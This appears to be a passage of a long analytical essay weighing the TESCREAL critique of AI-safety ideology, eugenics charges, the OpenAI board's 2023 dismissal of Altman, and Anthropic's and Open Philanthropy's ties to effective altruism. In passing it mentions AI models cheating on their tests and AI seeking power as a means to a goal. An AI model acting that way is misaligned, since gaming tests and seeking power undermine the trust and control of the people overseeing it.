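The best evidence that the TESCREAL movements are connected is the overlap in the people involved. Bostrom fits nearly every letter of the acronym, and his institute at Oxford shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism for years. Gebru says that members of the various groups "all go to the same conferences". She also notes that Elon Musk and Peter Thiel funded DeepMind and that most of Anthropic's early funding came from Sam Bankman-Fried.

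The ideas in the bundle are less uniform. Torres finds a wish to maximise value throughout it, but grants that someone can be a transhumanist, an effective altruist or even a longtermist without being a utilitarian. Gebru says in the same conversation that the "REAL" part of the acronym does not have to be transhumanist.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, a reply in the magazine *Asterisk*, thinks the concept of TESCREAL is useful for describing what people in Silicon Valley take for granted. Yudkowsky wants to pause AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks people who delay AI are responsible for deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique, that AI will do much to determine the future, and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who both believe in voting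 and free speech. A medieval peasant would notice these shared beliefs, and it would help to tell him that they are part of liberal democracy.

Brennan accuses Torres of treating anyone who accepts one of the seven ideologies as accepting them all, which is like inferring a senator's views on tax from her belief in liberal democracy. Brennan says effective altruists commonly worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists or wanting to settle space.

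Neither side offers a survey of how many members of each group accept the other ideologies. The evidence about Bostrom and other leaders is good, but we can infer little from it about ordinary members.

### What the founders of AI companies believed

The evidence that these ideologies motivated the race to build AGI is also strongest for a few prominent people. While working on the paper, Gebru read an early book on AGI by Goertzel and a collaborator, and concluded that Goertzel wanted to build AGI to create beings beyond humanity. She also places Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, in the TESCREAL bundle.

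Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, cites a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei as further evidence. According to the profile, in 2007 Amodei talked enthusiastically to a friend about *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil predicts that AI will surpass the human brain. Torres says the profile also describes Yudkowsky's influence on Amodei. Amodei co-founded Anthropic fourteen years after that conversation, and a belief held long before starting a company is better evidence of motive than a shared office or a grant.

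The TESCREAL argument can explain why the AGI race started without explaining why it continues. In *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, which introduces the paper to the general public, Globaia notes that many people who work on AI are unaware of how close they are to these ideologies. Engineers who have never heard of cosmism must have other reasons for doing their work, and large investors mostly want a return. Torres writes in a later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, that techno-utopian ideologies have "inspired, launched, sustained, and accelerated" the race. The evidence about founders supports "inspired" and "launched". To support "sustained", Torres would have to show that companies would slow down if their leaders stopped believing in utopia, even while their rivals carried on.

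### Grouping the people who want to stop AI with those who want to speed it up

Gebru and Torres treat doomers and accelerationists as two schools within one movement. Torres says both imagine a future in which people become digital, live forever and colonise space, and that they differ mainly over how likely AGI is to kill everybody first. DAIR's web page about the paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, quotes Torres as calling effective accelerationists' and effective altruists' visions of the future "more or less identical". Gebru calls the promised utopia and the feared apocalypse "two sides of the same coin".

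Gebru's main example is Musk. After Google bought DeepMind, he warned about AI and helped found OpenAI. In 2023 he registered his own AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the pause letter appeared, signed the letter, and launched the company publicly that July. Gebru is wrong that he announced it the day after signing, but she is right about the pattern, and it is reasonable to distrust a warning from someone who is about to build what he warns against.

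Yudkowsky is a harder case for her, because he has no competing model to sell. Two doctors may both hope to cure a disease and still disagree about whether to give patients a drug that could kill them, and that disagreement matters more to the patients than the shared hope. The same is true for a government deciding whether to let companies build AGI. Andreessen says it should, while Yudkowsky, Gebru and Torres say it should not. Brennan points out that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one. The acronym therefore groups Yudkowsky with Andreessen, who disagrees with him on this question, and separates him from Gebru and Torres, who agree with him.

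The TESCREAL grouping makes more sense when the question is what should happen if AGI can be made safe. Yudkowsky would then want to build it, but Torres would still object to the future it was meant to create.

### The eugenics genealogy

Gebru says the link to eugenics was her main interest when she proposed the paper. She and Torres divide eugenics into two waves, which Jaiswal (2025) summarises in *The TESCREAL Bundle* for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters tried to change a population over many generations by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from doing so. The second followed advances in genetic engineering and biotechnology, which made it conceivable to alter human beings within a single generation.

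Transhumanism connects the two. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was president of the British Eugenics Society. Torres says that first-wave eugenicists had the basic idea of using selective breeding to create a superior species, rather than just the best possible humans. In the late twentieth century, transhumanists combined this aim with new technologies.

Huxley's position in both movements is good evidence that they share an origin. Torres argues that discriminatory attitudes survived, pointing to leading longtermists who have cited Charles Murray, an American writer known for his claims about race and intelligence, and to a 1980s book in which the philosopher Peter Singer endorsed infanticide for some disabled babies. Torres also cites Bostrom's 1996 email and his later concern about "dysgenic pressures", the idea that less intelligent people might have more children.

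These examples are real, and some are ugly. But Torres describes an early article in the project as "cataloging some of the more egregious and shocking instances", and a catalogue of the worst cases cannot show how common such views are. To find that out, somebody would have to compare longtermists with a similar group, such as other philosophers or software engineers. Singer's book appeared more than twenty years before effective altruism began, so it shows what one of the movement's inspirations believed, not what its members believe.

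Transhumanists can reply that twentieth-century eugenicists used state power, whereas transhumanists want individuals and parents to choose. Torres answers that such "liberal eugenics" would restrict freedom in practice. This is plausible if, for example, parents felt forced to enhance their children because everybody else was doing so. But this argument is about the effects of enhancement, and it doesn't depend on Huxley having joined a eugenics society.

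Many other things descend from eugenics, and if that descent were enough to condemn a practice, it would also condemn audits of biased algorithms. Galton developed the statistical concept of correlation, which researchers now use to detect discrimination in hiring. Anita Say Chan's book *Predatory Data* connects the prediction techniques of past eugenicists with today's big data. Chan appeared with Torres and Gebru at an event held by Data & Society, a research institute in New York.

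*Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the genealogical method to Gebru and Torres themselves. It traces almost everything they say about the bundle to theological and ideological debates of the early to mid-twentieth century, including debates over Christian postmillennialism, the belief that a golden age on Earth will come before Christ returns. Even if this is right, it does not refute their claims, just as tracing transhumanism to Huxley does not refute transhumanism.

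Brennan's long reply never discusses eugenics. This is a serious omission, because the charge of eugenics is in the paper's title and is the part readers are most likely to remember.

### Safety language and accountability

Gebru argues that talk of safety helps companies avoid accountability, and most of her evidence comes from OpenAI. When the company was announcing plans to align AGI, workers in Kenya had been filtering ChatGPT's output. One told a reporter that after five months he had lost his family because of his mental state. Gebru thinks longtermism suits billionaires because it lets them believe that saving humanity matters more than how they treat their workers. She says Geoffrey Hinton called her concerns about language models minuscule compared with his own.

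This shows that companies can cause harm while talking about safety. To show that the talk helps them escape responsibility, she would need a case in which a court or regulator went easier on a company because of what it had said about AGI. A contractor employed the Kenyan workers, which may better explain why OpenAI did not have to answer to them.

Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, describes a more specific mechanism. Leading companies say that AGI could be catastrophic, then argue that only prominent firms with strong internal rules should be licensed to build it. Licensing would keep out competitors, and because the companies work in secret, outsiders still could not check what they were doing. This danger is real, but it depends on how a government writes the licence. A licence that required outside inspections would make the companies more accountable than they are now.

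Critics can also argue for accountability without tracing AI safety's ideas back to groups such as the Extropians. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both present and long-term risks seriously. They object to "longtermist abstractions" because, they argue, extreme positions, whether optimistic or pessimistic, hinder effective AI governance.

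### Systems with defined tasks

Of the paper's arguments, the recommendation to build systems with defined tasks depends least on anyone's beliefs. If a hospital buys software that looks for tumours in X-rays, engineers can specify which machines, patients and conditions it is for, test it within those limits, and tell doctors not to use it for anything else. Nobody can write such a specification for a system that is supposed to do everything, so nobody knows when the testing is complete.

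Some researchers have reached a similar conclusion without discussing eugenics. *Stop Treating ‘AGI’ as the North-Star Goal of AI Research*, a position paper from a 2025 machine learning conference, lists six "traps" that discussion of AGI makes worse, including an "illusion of consensus" and "supercharging bad science". It recommends that researchers set specific scientific, engineering and social goals.

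A system with a defined task can still be dangerous, as a program designed only to find poisonous molecules would be. Companies cannot test every use of a general system, but they can test it for particular dangers, such as whether it helps people make weapons. General systems are also now so widely used that following the recommendation would mean withdrawing products people rely on. These objections weaken the recommendation, but they concern engineering, and they would have been easier to discuss if the paper had not also accused the engineers' movement of eugenics.

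### Gleiberman's "Trojan horse"

In *Effective Altruism* (2023), Mollie Gleiberman, then a doctoral student at the University of Antwerp, makes a narrower accusation that is easier to check. She calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse for transhumanism". She argues that transhumanists learned to present their goals as a way of saving lives, which she calls "transhumanitarianism", and then used a movement known for fighting poverty to make those goals respectable.

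Documents from 2002 support her argument. James Hughes, a prominent transhumanist, wrote a strategy paper that year advising the movement to reject its "elitist anarcho-capitalist roots" and to support government action that would make new technologies safe and distribute them fairly. The Singularity Institute asked potential donors whether a small donation would do more good anywhere else, a question that already sounds like effective altruism, seven years before Giving What We Can was founded.

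In 2003 Bostrom calculated that colonising our local supercluster of galaxies one second sooner would allow more than 10<sup>29</sup> additional human lives. He concluded that utilitarians should put reducing existential risk ahead of speed, because extinction would lose all of the possible future lives and a delay only some of them. Gleiberman notes that he still wanted the technologies. In her view, admitting their dangers works as "inoculation", because a movement that points out the flaws in its own project is harder to attack. She argues that it also makes the technologies seem inevitable, so that people debate how to build AGI safely and forget to ask whether anyone should build it.

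She then lists grants from Open Philanthropy, the main funder of effective altruism. It gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, more than $8 million for research into ageing, and nearly $3 million to an MIT group that works on mapping the brain, which she considers the first step towards digital minds. It also funded the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel under the heading of AI safety, and he later co-founded a company whose warehouse robots replace human workers.

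This is strong evidence that ideas passed from transhumanism into effective altruism. The two movements are also linked through Toby Ord, who wrote the reversal test paper with Bostrom three years before he helped to start Giving What We Can. The grants are weaker evidence of a transhumanist plan, because research on ageing is also ordinary medicine, and what Abbeel did later does not show why someone funded his earlier work.

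The Trojan horse charge also implies concealment, but Gleiberman found most of her evidence in essays, websites and grant announcements that the people concerned had published themselves. Her best argument for concealment is that newcomers heard about malaria nets, while more committed members learned that AI and the far future should come first. That may well have misled some people. But the movement has given much more money to global health than to AI safety, which would be hard to explain if global health were only a disguise.

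Gleiberman wrote that effective altruists consider it wrong-headed to halt or ban the development of superintelligent AI. She quoted Nate Soares, who had written in 2018 that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI "wiping us out". Soares is now president of MIRI, which wants a halt until somebody solves alignment. He could consistently hold both views, so Gleiberman may be right about the future he hopes for, but she was wrong to infer that people with this hope would oppose a halt.

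### Three ideologies instead of seven

Grba, an artist and scholar in Belgrade, makes a similar criticism with fewer labels in a paper he reposted online in February 2026. He describes a "techno-utopian complex" of transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being, no matter where or when. His description improves on the acronym in one respect, because it names ideas rather than communities. He also says that existential risk studies and effective altruism are not monolithic.

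Grba's best point is about the method of calculating expected value, which is to multiply the value of each outcome of an action by its probability and add the results. This works when the probabilities are known, as in roulette, but nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a technology that does not exist yet will end the world. The method also needs a definition of "value", and Grba argues that Bostrom, by using terms such as "technological maturity" and "desirable future", assumes a transhumanist definition without defending it.

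Grba is less careful elsewhere. He says there is no reason to think that software with a predefined goal would adopt domination as its ultimate purpose, but under instrumental convergence an AI would seek power only as a means to its goal. His passages on eugenics and discriminatory attitudes rely heavily on Torres, so they do not independently confirm the charge.

### Is longtermism dangerous?

Torres gives three reasons for leaving longtermism: reading scholars who were not white men, finding its philosophical arguments weaker than expected, and studying utopian movements that became violent. Many of those movements combined a vision of paradise with the belief that the end justifies the means, and Torres thinks longtermism does too.

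Torres cites an estimate that 10<sup>58</sup> people could live in the future. If you accept it, an action that lowers the chance of extinction by only one in 10<sup>40</sup> saves an expected 10<sup>18</sup> lives, over a hundred million times the number of people now alive. The worry is that people could use this reasoning to justify almost any atrocity.

Brennan replies that philosophers who discuss such arguments mostly regard them as paradoxes and look for a way out. Analytic philosophy is full of repugnant thought experiments, and effective altruists talk about "getting off the crazy train", meaning refusing to follow an argument any further. The case for worrying about AI also doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. A 10% chance of AI killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting any future people. Brennan thinks the main disagreement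 between Torres and the longtermists is over how likely AI is to kill everyone. Brennan adds that Torres mostly objects to things every social movement does, such as fundraising and taking part in government.

Brennan's reply is convincing about AI but less so about the danger of the philosophy. Brennan admits that effective altruists and rationalists, unlike most professional ethicists, put some of their philosophical conclusions into practice, "and there, of course, comes the danger". Bankman-Fried's fellow effective altruists condemned his fraud, as Brennan says, but only after it came to light, and we cannot infer from their condemnation whether his moral views made the fraud easier for him.

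Torres has written that we should "slow down or completely halt further technological innovation" and has called for an end to economic growth. Brennan replies that only half of children used to live to 15, compared with 96% now, and asks what would happen to premature babies who need machines to survive. This is a good objection to Torres's politics, but it does not address the description of the TESCREAL bundle. It also does not apply to Gebru, who describes herself as a technologist and whom Brennan mostly sets aside.

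### Left-wing transhumanism

Hughes, whose strategy paper Gleiberman quotes, is also one of the acronym's main opponents. He and Eli Sennesh, a postdoctoral researcher at Vanderbilt University, wrote the essay "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". According to a copy of the Wikipedia article on TESCREAL on Kris Yotam's wiki, they call the idea a conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with incompatible principles. They argued against the acronym again in November 2025 on *Are We Living in Fast Times?*, a Bungacast podcast episode that also discussed what could replace "bourgeois futurism".

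Hughes is a counterexample to part of the argument. Torres wrote in November 2026 that longtermism is "just libertarian (Extropian) transhumanism plus space expansionism", built on a utilitarian foundation. Hughes is a transhumanist who rejected libertarianism in 2002 and wanted governments to share the benefits of technology. If his position is coherent, wanting to overcome biological limits does not commit anyone to rule by billionaires, and the left can share that goal while objecting to who owns the technology. Gleiberman reads Hughes's strategy paper as a plan for rebranding, but a sincere social democrat would have written the same paper, and we cannot tell from the text alone which reading is right.

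"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a term for the 2024 paper, though. Gebru and Torres rely on published books and open affiliations, and their argument doesn't depend on a secret plan. Gleiberman comes closer to alleging one with his metaphor. So did Torres, who said in September 2026 that what "appears to be a coordinated effort" among "TESCREAL folks" had publicised a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, although campaigners routinely coordinate publicity.

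### Torres's later answers

The paper itself contains an answer to the charge of guilt by association. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone building AGI holds these views, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary. Torres has since gone further. *AI Safety, Explained* (Torres, 2026) reproduces a social media post from that September which defines TESCREAL as "just a name for the Silicon Valley worldview". By that definition, a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts that worldview.

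This definition answers the objection that few people hold all seven beliefs, because it doesn't require anyone to hold them all. But it makes the word less informative. If TESCREAL means whatever Silicon Valley believes, then Silicon Valley believes in it by definition, and showing that a particular researcher shares the attitudes of the eugenicists still requires evidence about that researcher.

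In the same essay, Torres argues that the aims of AI safety, "as traditionally conceived", are themselves utopian. On Torres's account, Bostrom introduced "existential risk" for events that would prevent a future full of digital posthumans, and alignment means ensuring that superintelligent AI does not cause an existential catastrophe. Torres concludes that "alignment" means the AI brings about this utopia, and calls the aim broadly "pro-extinctionist" because the posthumans would take our place.

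The conclusion does not follow. In the 2003 paper that Gleiberman quotes, Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Someone can want to prevent the annihilation without wanting posthumans. Most alignment researchers today also use "alignment" in a more modest sense, to mean making systems do what people intend. Torres's qualification is therefore important. The argument has some force against Yudkowsky, who hoped for what he called a "glorious transhumanist future", but much less against someone hired last year to find out why a model cheats on its tests.

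In a reference entry, Torres answers a different complaint, that critics should deal with present harms before they worry about transhumanism. Torres says that other critics write about deepfakes, exploited workers or the environmental harm of language models, whereas the TESCREAL framework addresses the "root causes" of the race to build AGI. The framework's usefulness depends on whether these ideologies still drive the race, and this is the part of the TESCREAL argument with the weakest evidence.

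### From abbreviation to accusation

The press was using the term "TESCREAL" ten months before the paper appeared in a journal. Torres (2023), in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the last article in a Truthdig series on eugenics, reported in June 2023 that the *Financial Times*, Business Insider and VentureBeat had already used or investigated it. Andreessen had "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while, probably as a joke, but others still used the term as an accusation.

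Some journalists and commentators use "TESCREAL" to explain an unfamiliar subculture, which is the use Brennan approves of. Others use it to explain a political change. An article by Dave Troy in *The Washington Spectator* promised to reveal the "weird ideologies behind Silicon Valley's rightward turn", although several of the people the acronym covers, including Hughes, are on the left. Ethan Zuckerman used the term in *Prospect* to argue that the quarrel between doomers and accelerationists overshadows more important questions, such as whom AI systems include and exclude.

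Zuckerman's use of TESCREAL is boundary work, because it moves the line between the AI industry and its critics. Safety researchers often present themselves as critics of the companies. If they belong to the same movement as the companies' founders, their warnings are part of an argument inside the industry, and AI ethics researchers are the real outside critics. This resembles the Edinburgh anatomists' treatment of the phrenologists, except that Gebru and Torres mainly accuse their rivals of being on the industry's side rather than of incompetence.

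Opponents of the TESCREAL argument have started to reply with acronyms of their own. *The Great Idolatry*, a Substack essay, complains that "TESCREAL" has become "trendy" among technology sceptics and proposes "R9PRESENTATIONALism" for an arts movement it opposes.

By November 2026 the word "TESCREAL" had spread to homemade magazines in Seattle, and Torres was founding an "anti-TESCREAL institute" to influence newly elected progressives in Congress. The institute did not yet have a name or a website, and Torres was asking readers to help fund it.

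## How AI safety organisations stepped away from the effective altruism label

While critics were linking AI safety to effective altruism, many people who worked on AI safety were trying to distance the field from the movement. They had little reason to do so before November 2022. Effective altruism had been growing steadily, according to eNCA, and its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a celebrated billionaire who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

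FTX collapsed that month, with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to make money that he could give away, which effective altruists had recommended as "earning to give", so outsiders could blame effective altruism as well as him. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, says that Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction damaged the movement's reputation. AI safety organisations lost grants they had been counting on, and their association with the movement became embarrassing.

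The fraud was a good reason to doubt effective altruists' judgement of people, but it had no bearing on whether advanced AI is dangerous. An organisation could therefore drop the label without changing any of its beliefs. This makes the next four years hard to interpret, because outsiders may not be able to tell whether an organisation that dropped the label also changed its beliefs.

### Why OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman

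On November 17, 2023, about two weeks after a jury convicted Bankman-Fried, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors voted for the dismissal: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley had been a trustee of the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism. Much of the press pointed to these ties and described the dismissal as an attempt by effective altruists who feared AI to stop a company that was building it.

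The directors have consistently given a different explanation. Fortune (2024) reported Toner's first detailed public account. In October 2023 she co-wrote a paper that compared Anthropic's approach to safety favourably with OpenAI's. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to try to push her off the board, while they were already seriously discussing whether to fire him.

Toner gave a similar account under oath in May 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Robertson and Lopatto's live coverage (2026) reports her testimony that the process began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman, and that the reason was a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty, not any single act. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, was not on the board and had no known connection to effective altruism. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology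 chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) quotes her testimony that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

OpenAI, whose interests were opposed to the former directors', largely agrees with them about why Altman was fired. After he returned, the company had the law firm WilmerHale investigate. OpenAI says the firm found a "breakdown in trust" and concluded that the decision to fire him did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, or the pace of development. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it published only a summary. But Toner and McCauley did not complain in their response that the firm had overlooked safety. According to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024), they said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and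 resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable".

Safety still mattered to the decision indirectly. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports McCauley's testimony that the board doubted it could trust what Altman said, and that others at the company were copying his dishonesty. She also doubted that the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business, at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". A director who thinks a company may build something catastrophic will care more about being misled by the person who runs it. Effective altruism may therefore have made Toner and McCauley less willing to tolerate Altman.

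Toner and McCauley's ties to effective altruism can't explain Altman's dismissal from OpenAI. They had two of the board's six votes, and the dismissal would have failed if either Sutskever or D'Angelo had opposed it. Sutskever did worry about superintelligence, but so do many people outside the movement. D'Angelo is not known as an effective altruist or a campaigner for AI safety.

The story of an effective altruist coup spread anyway, partly because of the events that followed Altman's dismissal. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. McCauley testified that directors heard Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The board chose Emmett Shear, who had links to the rationalists, as interim chief executive. Murati and Sutskever changed sides, and Altman was back within five days. Some effective altruists think both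 camps were by then treating the dispute as a referendum on their movement, whatever had started it. Others reply that any honest director should dismiss a chief executive who lies to the board, whether or not the lies concern safety.

Reports from the 2026 trial were mostly about honesty. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) says that former directors faulted Altman's honesty and integrity, and that these criticisms were not new. By then the earlier version of events had been circulating for two and a half years, and people in the AI industry had one more reason to avoid the effective altruism label.

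### Anthropic's ties to the movement

Anthropic has more documented ties to effective altruism than any other leading AI company. The fullest list is in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), which an effective altruist posted on the movement's forum under a throwaway name. The writer accused the company's leaders of playing down the ties, borrowing the phrase "consistently candid" from the OpenAI board.

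Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge to give away at least a tenth of one's income. He wrote a guest post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions, and shared a house with Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano. Amanda Askell, an early Anthropic employee who shapes Claude's character, was the 67th to sign the pledge and was once married to William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism.

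Bankman-Fried, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, three of effective altruism's largest funders, were early investors in Anthropic. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI and then joined Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's board in 2023. In March 2025 the three members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help govern the company, were the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a former managing director of GiveWell, and the head of a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

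Anthropic kept hiring from the effective altruism movement after the label became unpopular. Fortune (2025) reported that Karnofsky had joined in January 2025 to work on safety strategy. Anthropic had not announced the hire, but he had updated his LinkedIn profile. That autumn Joe Carlsmith, who had led Open Philanthropy's research into when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be, left for Anthropic to help write Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He explained the move publicly and at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025).

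### What the Amodeis have said about it

Before the FTX collapse, the Amodeis spoke warmly about the movement. According to a forum comment, Daniela Amodei and Karnofsky's 2017 wedding page described them as "both excited about effective altruism". The commenter thought Daniela had written the page. Other readers thought it was unfair to quote somebody's wedding page. On a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2022, Daniela recalled that her brother had been "a very early GiveWell fan", probably in 2007 or 2008.

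Her tone had changed by March 28, 2025, when *Wired* published a profile of Anthropic by Steven Levy. Asked about effective altruism, she said, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism. I don't identify with that terminology." She added that it seemed to her "a bit of an outdated term". Askell told Levy that she had met effective altruists at the company, but that "it's not a theme of the organization".

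Two days later burner2 called such answers dishonest, and most of the replies agreed that they were at least evasive. Daniela Amodei may well not identify with the term, as she said, and nobody else can correct her on that. But it is hard to believe that she knew little about a movement whose main grantmaker her husband had helped to found, or that she thought the term was outdated when organisations she knew well were still using it.

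She gave a better answer in a later interview, where she compared herself to people who "overlap with a political ideology in some ways" without having a political affiliation. With this comparison, she acknowledged the ideas she shares with effective altruism and explained why she rejects the label. Forum readers disagreed about whether her position had softened or the company had only improved its wording because it had been ridiculed.

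Her brother's position is less clear from the reporting. Scribner wrote in September 2026 that neither of the Amodeis had ever identified as an effective altruist. Two months later eNCA reported that Dario Amodei "now distances himself" from the movement, and made the stronger claim in a photo caption that he "denies any link". If he did deny any link, he was wrong, because he had signed the pledge. The weaker wording is consistent with Scribner's report, since people can sign a pledge and advise a foundation without calling themselves effective altruists. If Scribner's report is right, his distance from the label may predate the scandal.

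### Is Anthropic an effective altruist company?

Writers who call Anthropic an effective altruist company have evidence beyond its leaders' friendships. Its first stated value is to make decisions that "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run", which is close to a definition of longtermism. It has also hired a researcher to study whether AI models have welfare, a subject that few people outside the movement had discussed. All seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares. In *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, Sataua (2026) valued their combined holdings at about $99.3 billion, based on the most recent private price.

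The pledge is weaker evidence of a link to effective altruism than its size suggests. Rich people outside the movement also promise to give away most of their money, and effective altruism differs in how it chooses recipients. Anthropic's share filing does not specify the recipients and describes the pledges as voluntary and revocable. Dario Amodei says he is giving because he fears "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", an argument about inequality that many of the movement's critics would accept.

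Some hostile writers have looked for effective altruism in Claude itself. In *The cult that wants to give human rights to robots*, Orlowski (2026) says that Claude's constitution reflects a "misanthropic, ultra-utilitarian" agenda whose influence had been well hidden until a newspaper profiled Askell. But Anthropic's links to effective altruism were already public in 2023, when the *New York Times* reporter Kevin Roose described staff wearing clothes from the movement's conferences to the office and said the company's ties to it were hard to keep track of. Askell's and Carlsmith's backgrounds are a good reason to check the constitution for utilitarianism, but they don't show that it is utilitarian. The 2023 version took some of its rules from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Philosophers usually regard such rights as a limit on maximising total welfare, so borrowing them fits poorly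 with an ultra-utilitarian agenda.

Anthropic's governance is a better test, because it determines whether effective altruists could control the company if their interests diverged from its own. The trust can appoint a majority of the board, but under the structure planned for the share sale, the seven founders would jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Each could give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how to cast those votes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he thinks looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". So the founders control Anthropic, and whether effective altruists control it depends on what the founders believe, not on who sits on the trust.

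Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI and takes the risk of extinction seriously, also found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly. He thinks the company wants to claim a great mission while sounding as normal as possible. Its investors are an obvious reason to sound normal. The largest private shareholders reportedly include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, none of which invested to promote effective altruism.

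Many of Anthropic's fiercest opponents are also effective altruists. Some accuse its leaders of breaking safety commitments and lobbying against strong regulation, and advise people to treat it as an ordinary AI company racing its rivals. This shows that the movement doesn't represent the company, but it is weaker evidence about the company's own staff. Probably the most accurate description came from an employee who calls himself an effective altruist. He told burner2 that Anthropic was vastly more influenced by the movement than almost any other large company, but vastly less than an actual effective altruist organisation.

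In *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, written the day the shares began trading, Shultz (2026) says that many of the company's new millionaires and billionaires are effective altruists "hiding in plain sight", or are at least curious about the movement. Some surely are effective altruists. But if showing some interest is enough to count, and people who reject the label may be hiding, it's hard to see what an employee could say to be excluded from the group.

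### Open Philanthropy becomes Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, the effective altruism movement's largest funder, renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. It had mostly served as the staff of Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) says that the organisation now worked with many other donors, but that outsiders still took it for one couple's foundation. A dozen partners, for example, had put over $125 million into its fund against lead poisoning.

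It also gave two smaller reasons. In 2014, "open" had referred partly to its unusual transparency, as staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert, but they had since stopped doing so. People also confused it with better-known organisations. An employee wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that some journalists had come to meetings thinking it was part of OpenAI, and that some grant applicants had mistaken it for George Soros's Open Society Foundations.

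None of these reasons concerns effective altruism, and there are good grounds for believing them. The old name did not mention the movement, so dropping it could do little to hide the connection. The new name combines "co", for cooperation, with "efficient", for cost-effectiveness, which is the movement's central idea. Several forum readers complained that it sounded too mathematical, and an organisation trying to look less like effective altruists would probably have picked a different name. The same employee answered "Nope" when asked whether the organisation's relationship with the movement was changing, and said that it would keep funding groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism.

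Like MIRI in 2013, Coefficient Giving said its mission was unchanged and wanted to appeal to people outside its original circle. Its communications director hoped the new website would make sense to readers "less steeped in our way of thinking", and Coefficient Giving (2025) describes the name change as part of an effort to help more funders.

Coefficient Giving turned its grant programmes into funds that outside donors can join one at a time, including one called Navigating Transformative AI. This change is less noticed than others, but it may do more to separate AI safety from effective altruism. Effective altruists compare causes and give to the one where money does the most good, whereas donors can join only the AI fund without comparing it with work on malaria or chicken welfare. Coefficient Giving accepts that the resulting mix of grants may differ from the one it would choose itself.

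### Should the two movements part?

Some effective altruists had wanted AI safety to become separate for their own movement's sake. In 2023 MacAskill wrote that he worried AI safety would "end up eating EA". Unlike campaigns against poverty and factory farming, which began long before effective altruism, AI safety had largely developed within effective altruism and the rationalist community, so it had few institutions of its own. He thought local groups were especially at risk, because it is easier to count new AI safety researchers than people who have thought carefully about how to do good.

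In *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, published that September, Barnes (2023) responded to this worry by suggesting that AI safety should grow among machine learning researchers, while effective altruism should grow in other causes and as a movement in its own right. Ideally, effective altruists would then be one group of contributors among many in AI safety, as they are in global health. He called this "rough speculation" and said he was very uncertain.

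Several people who replied to *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety* supported it with practical arguments. One compared effective altruism to a university, which people leave once they have learned what they came for. Another had met someone at a 2023 effective altruism conference in London who had not known that AI safety would be discussed there, and who came only because of a tip after an AI safety fellowship. The field can miss recruits like this if it has no identity of its own.

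People who worked on global health had the most to lose from staying together. One commenter estimated that effective altruists had spent about $400 million on global health in 2021. That was well under 1% of the nearly $70 billion the world spent on development assistance for health that year, and anyone who felt out of place had plenty of other organisations to join. When another commenter was deciding whether to attend a conference in Boston, the organisers told them that about 10% of the participants would be focused on global health.

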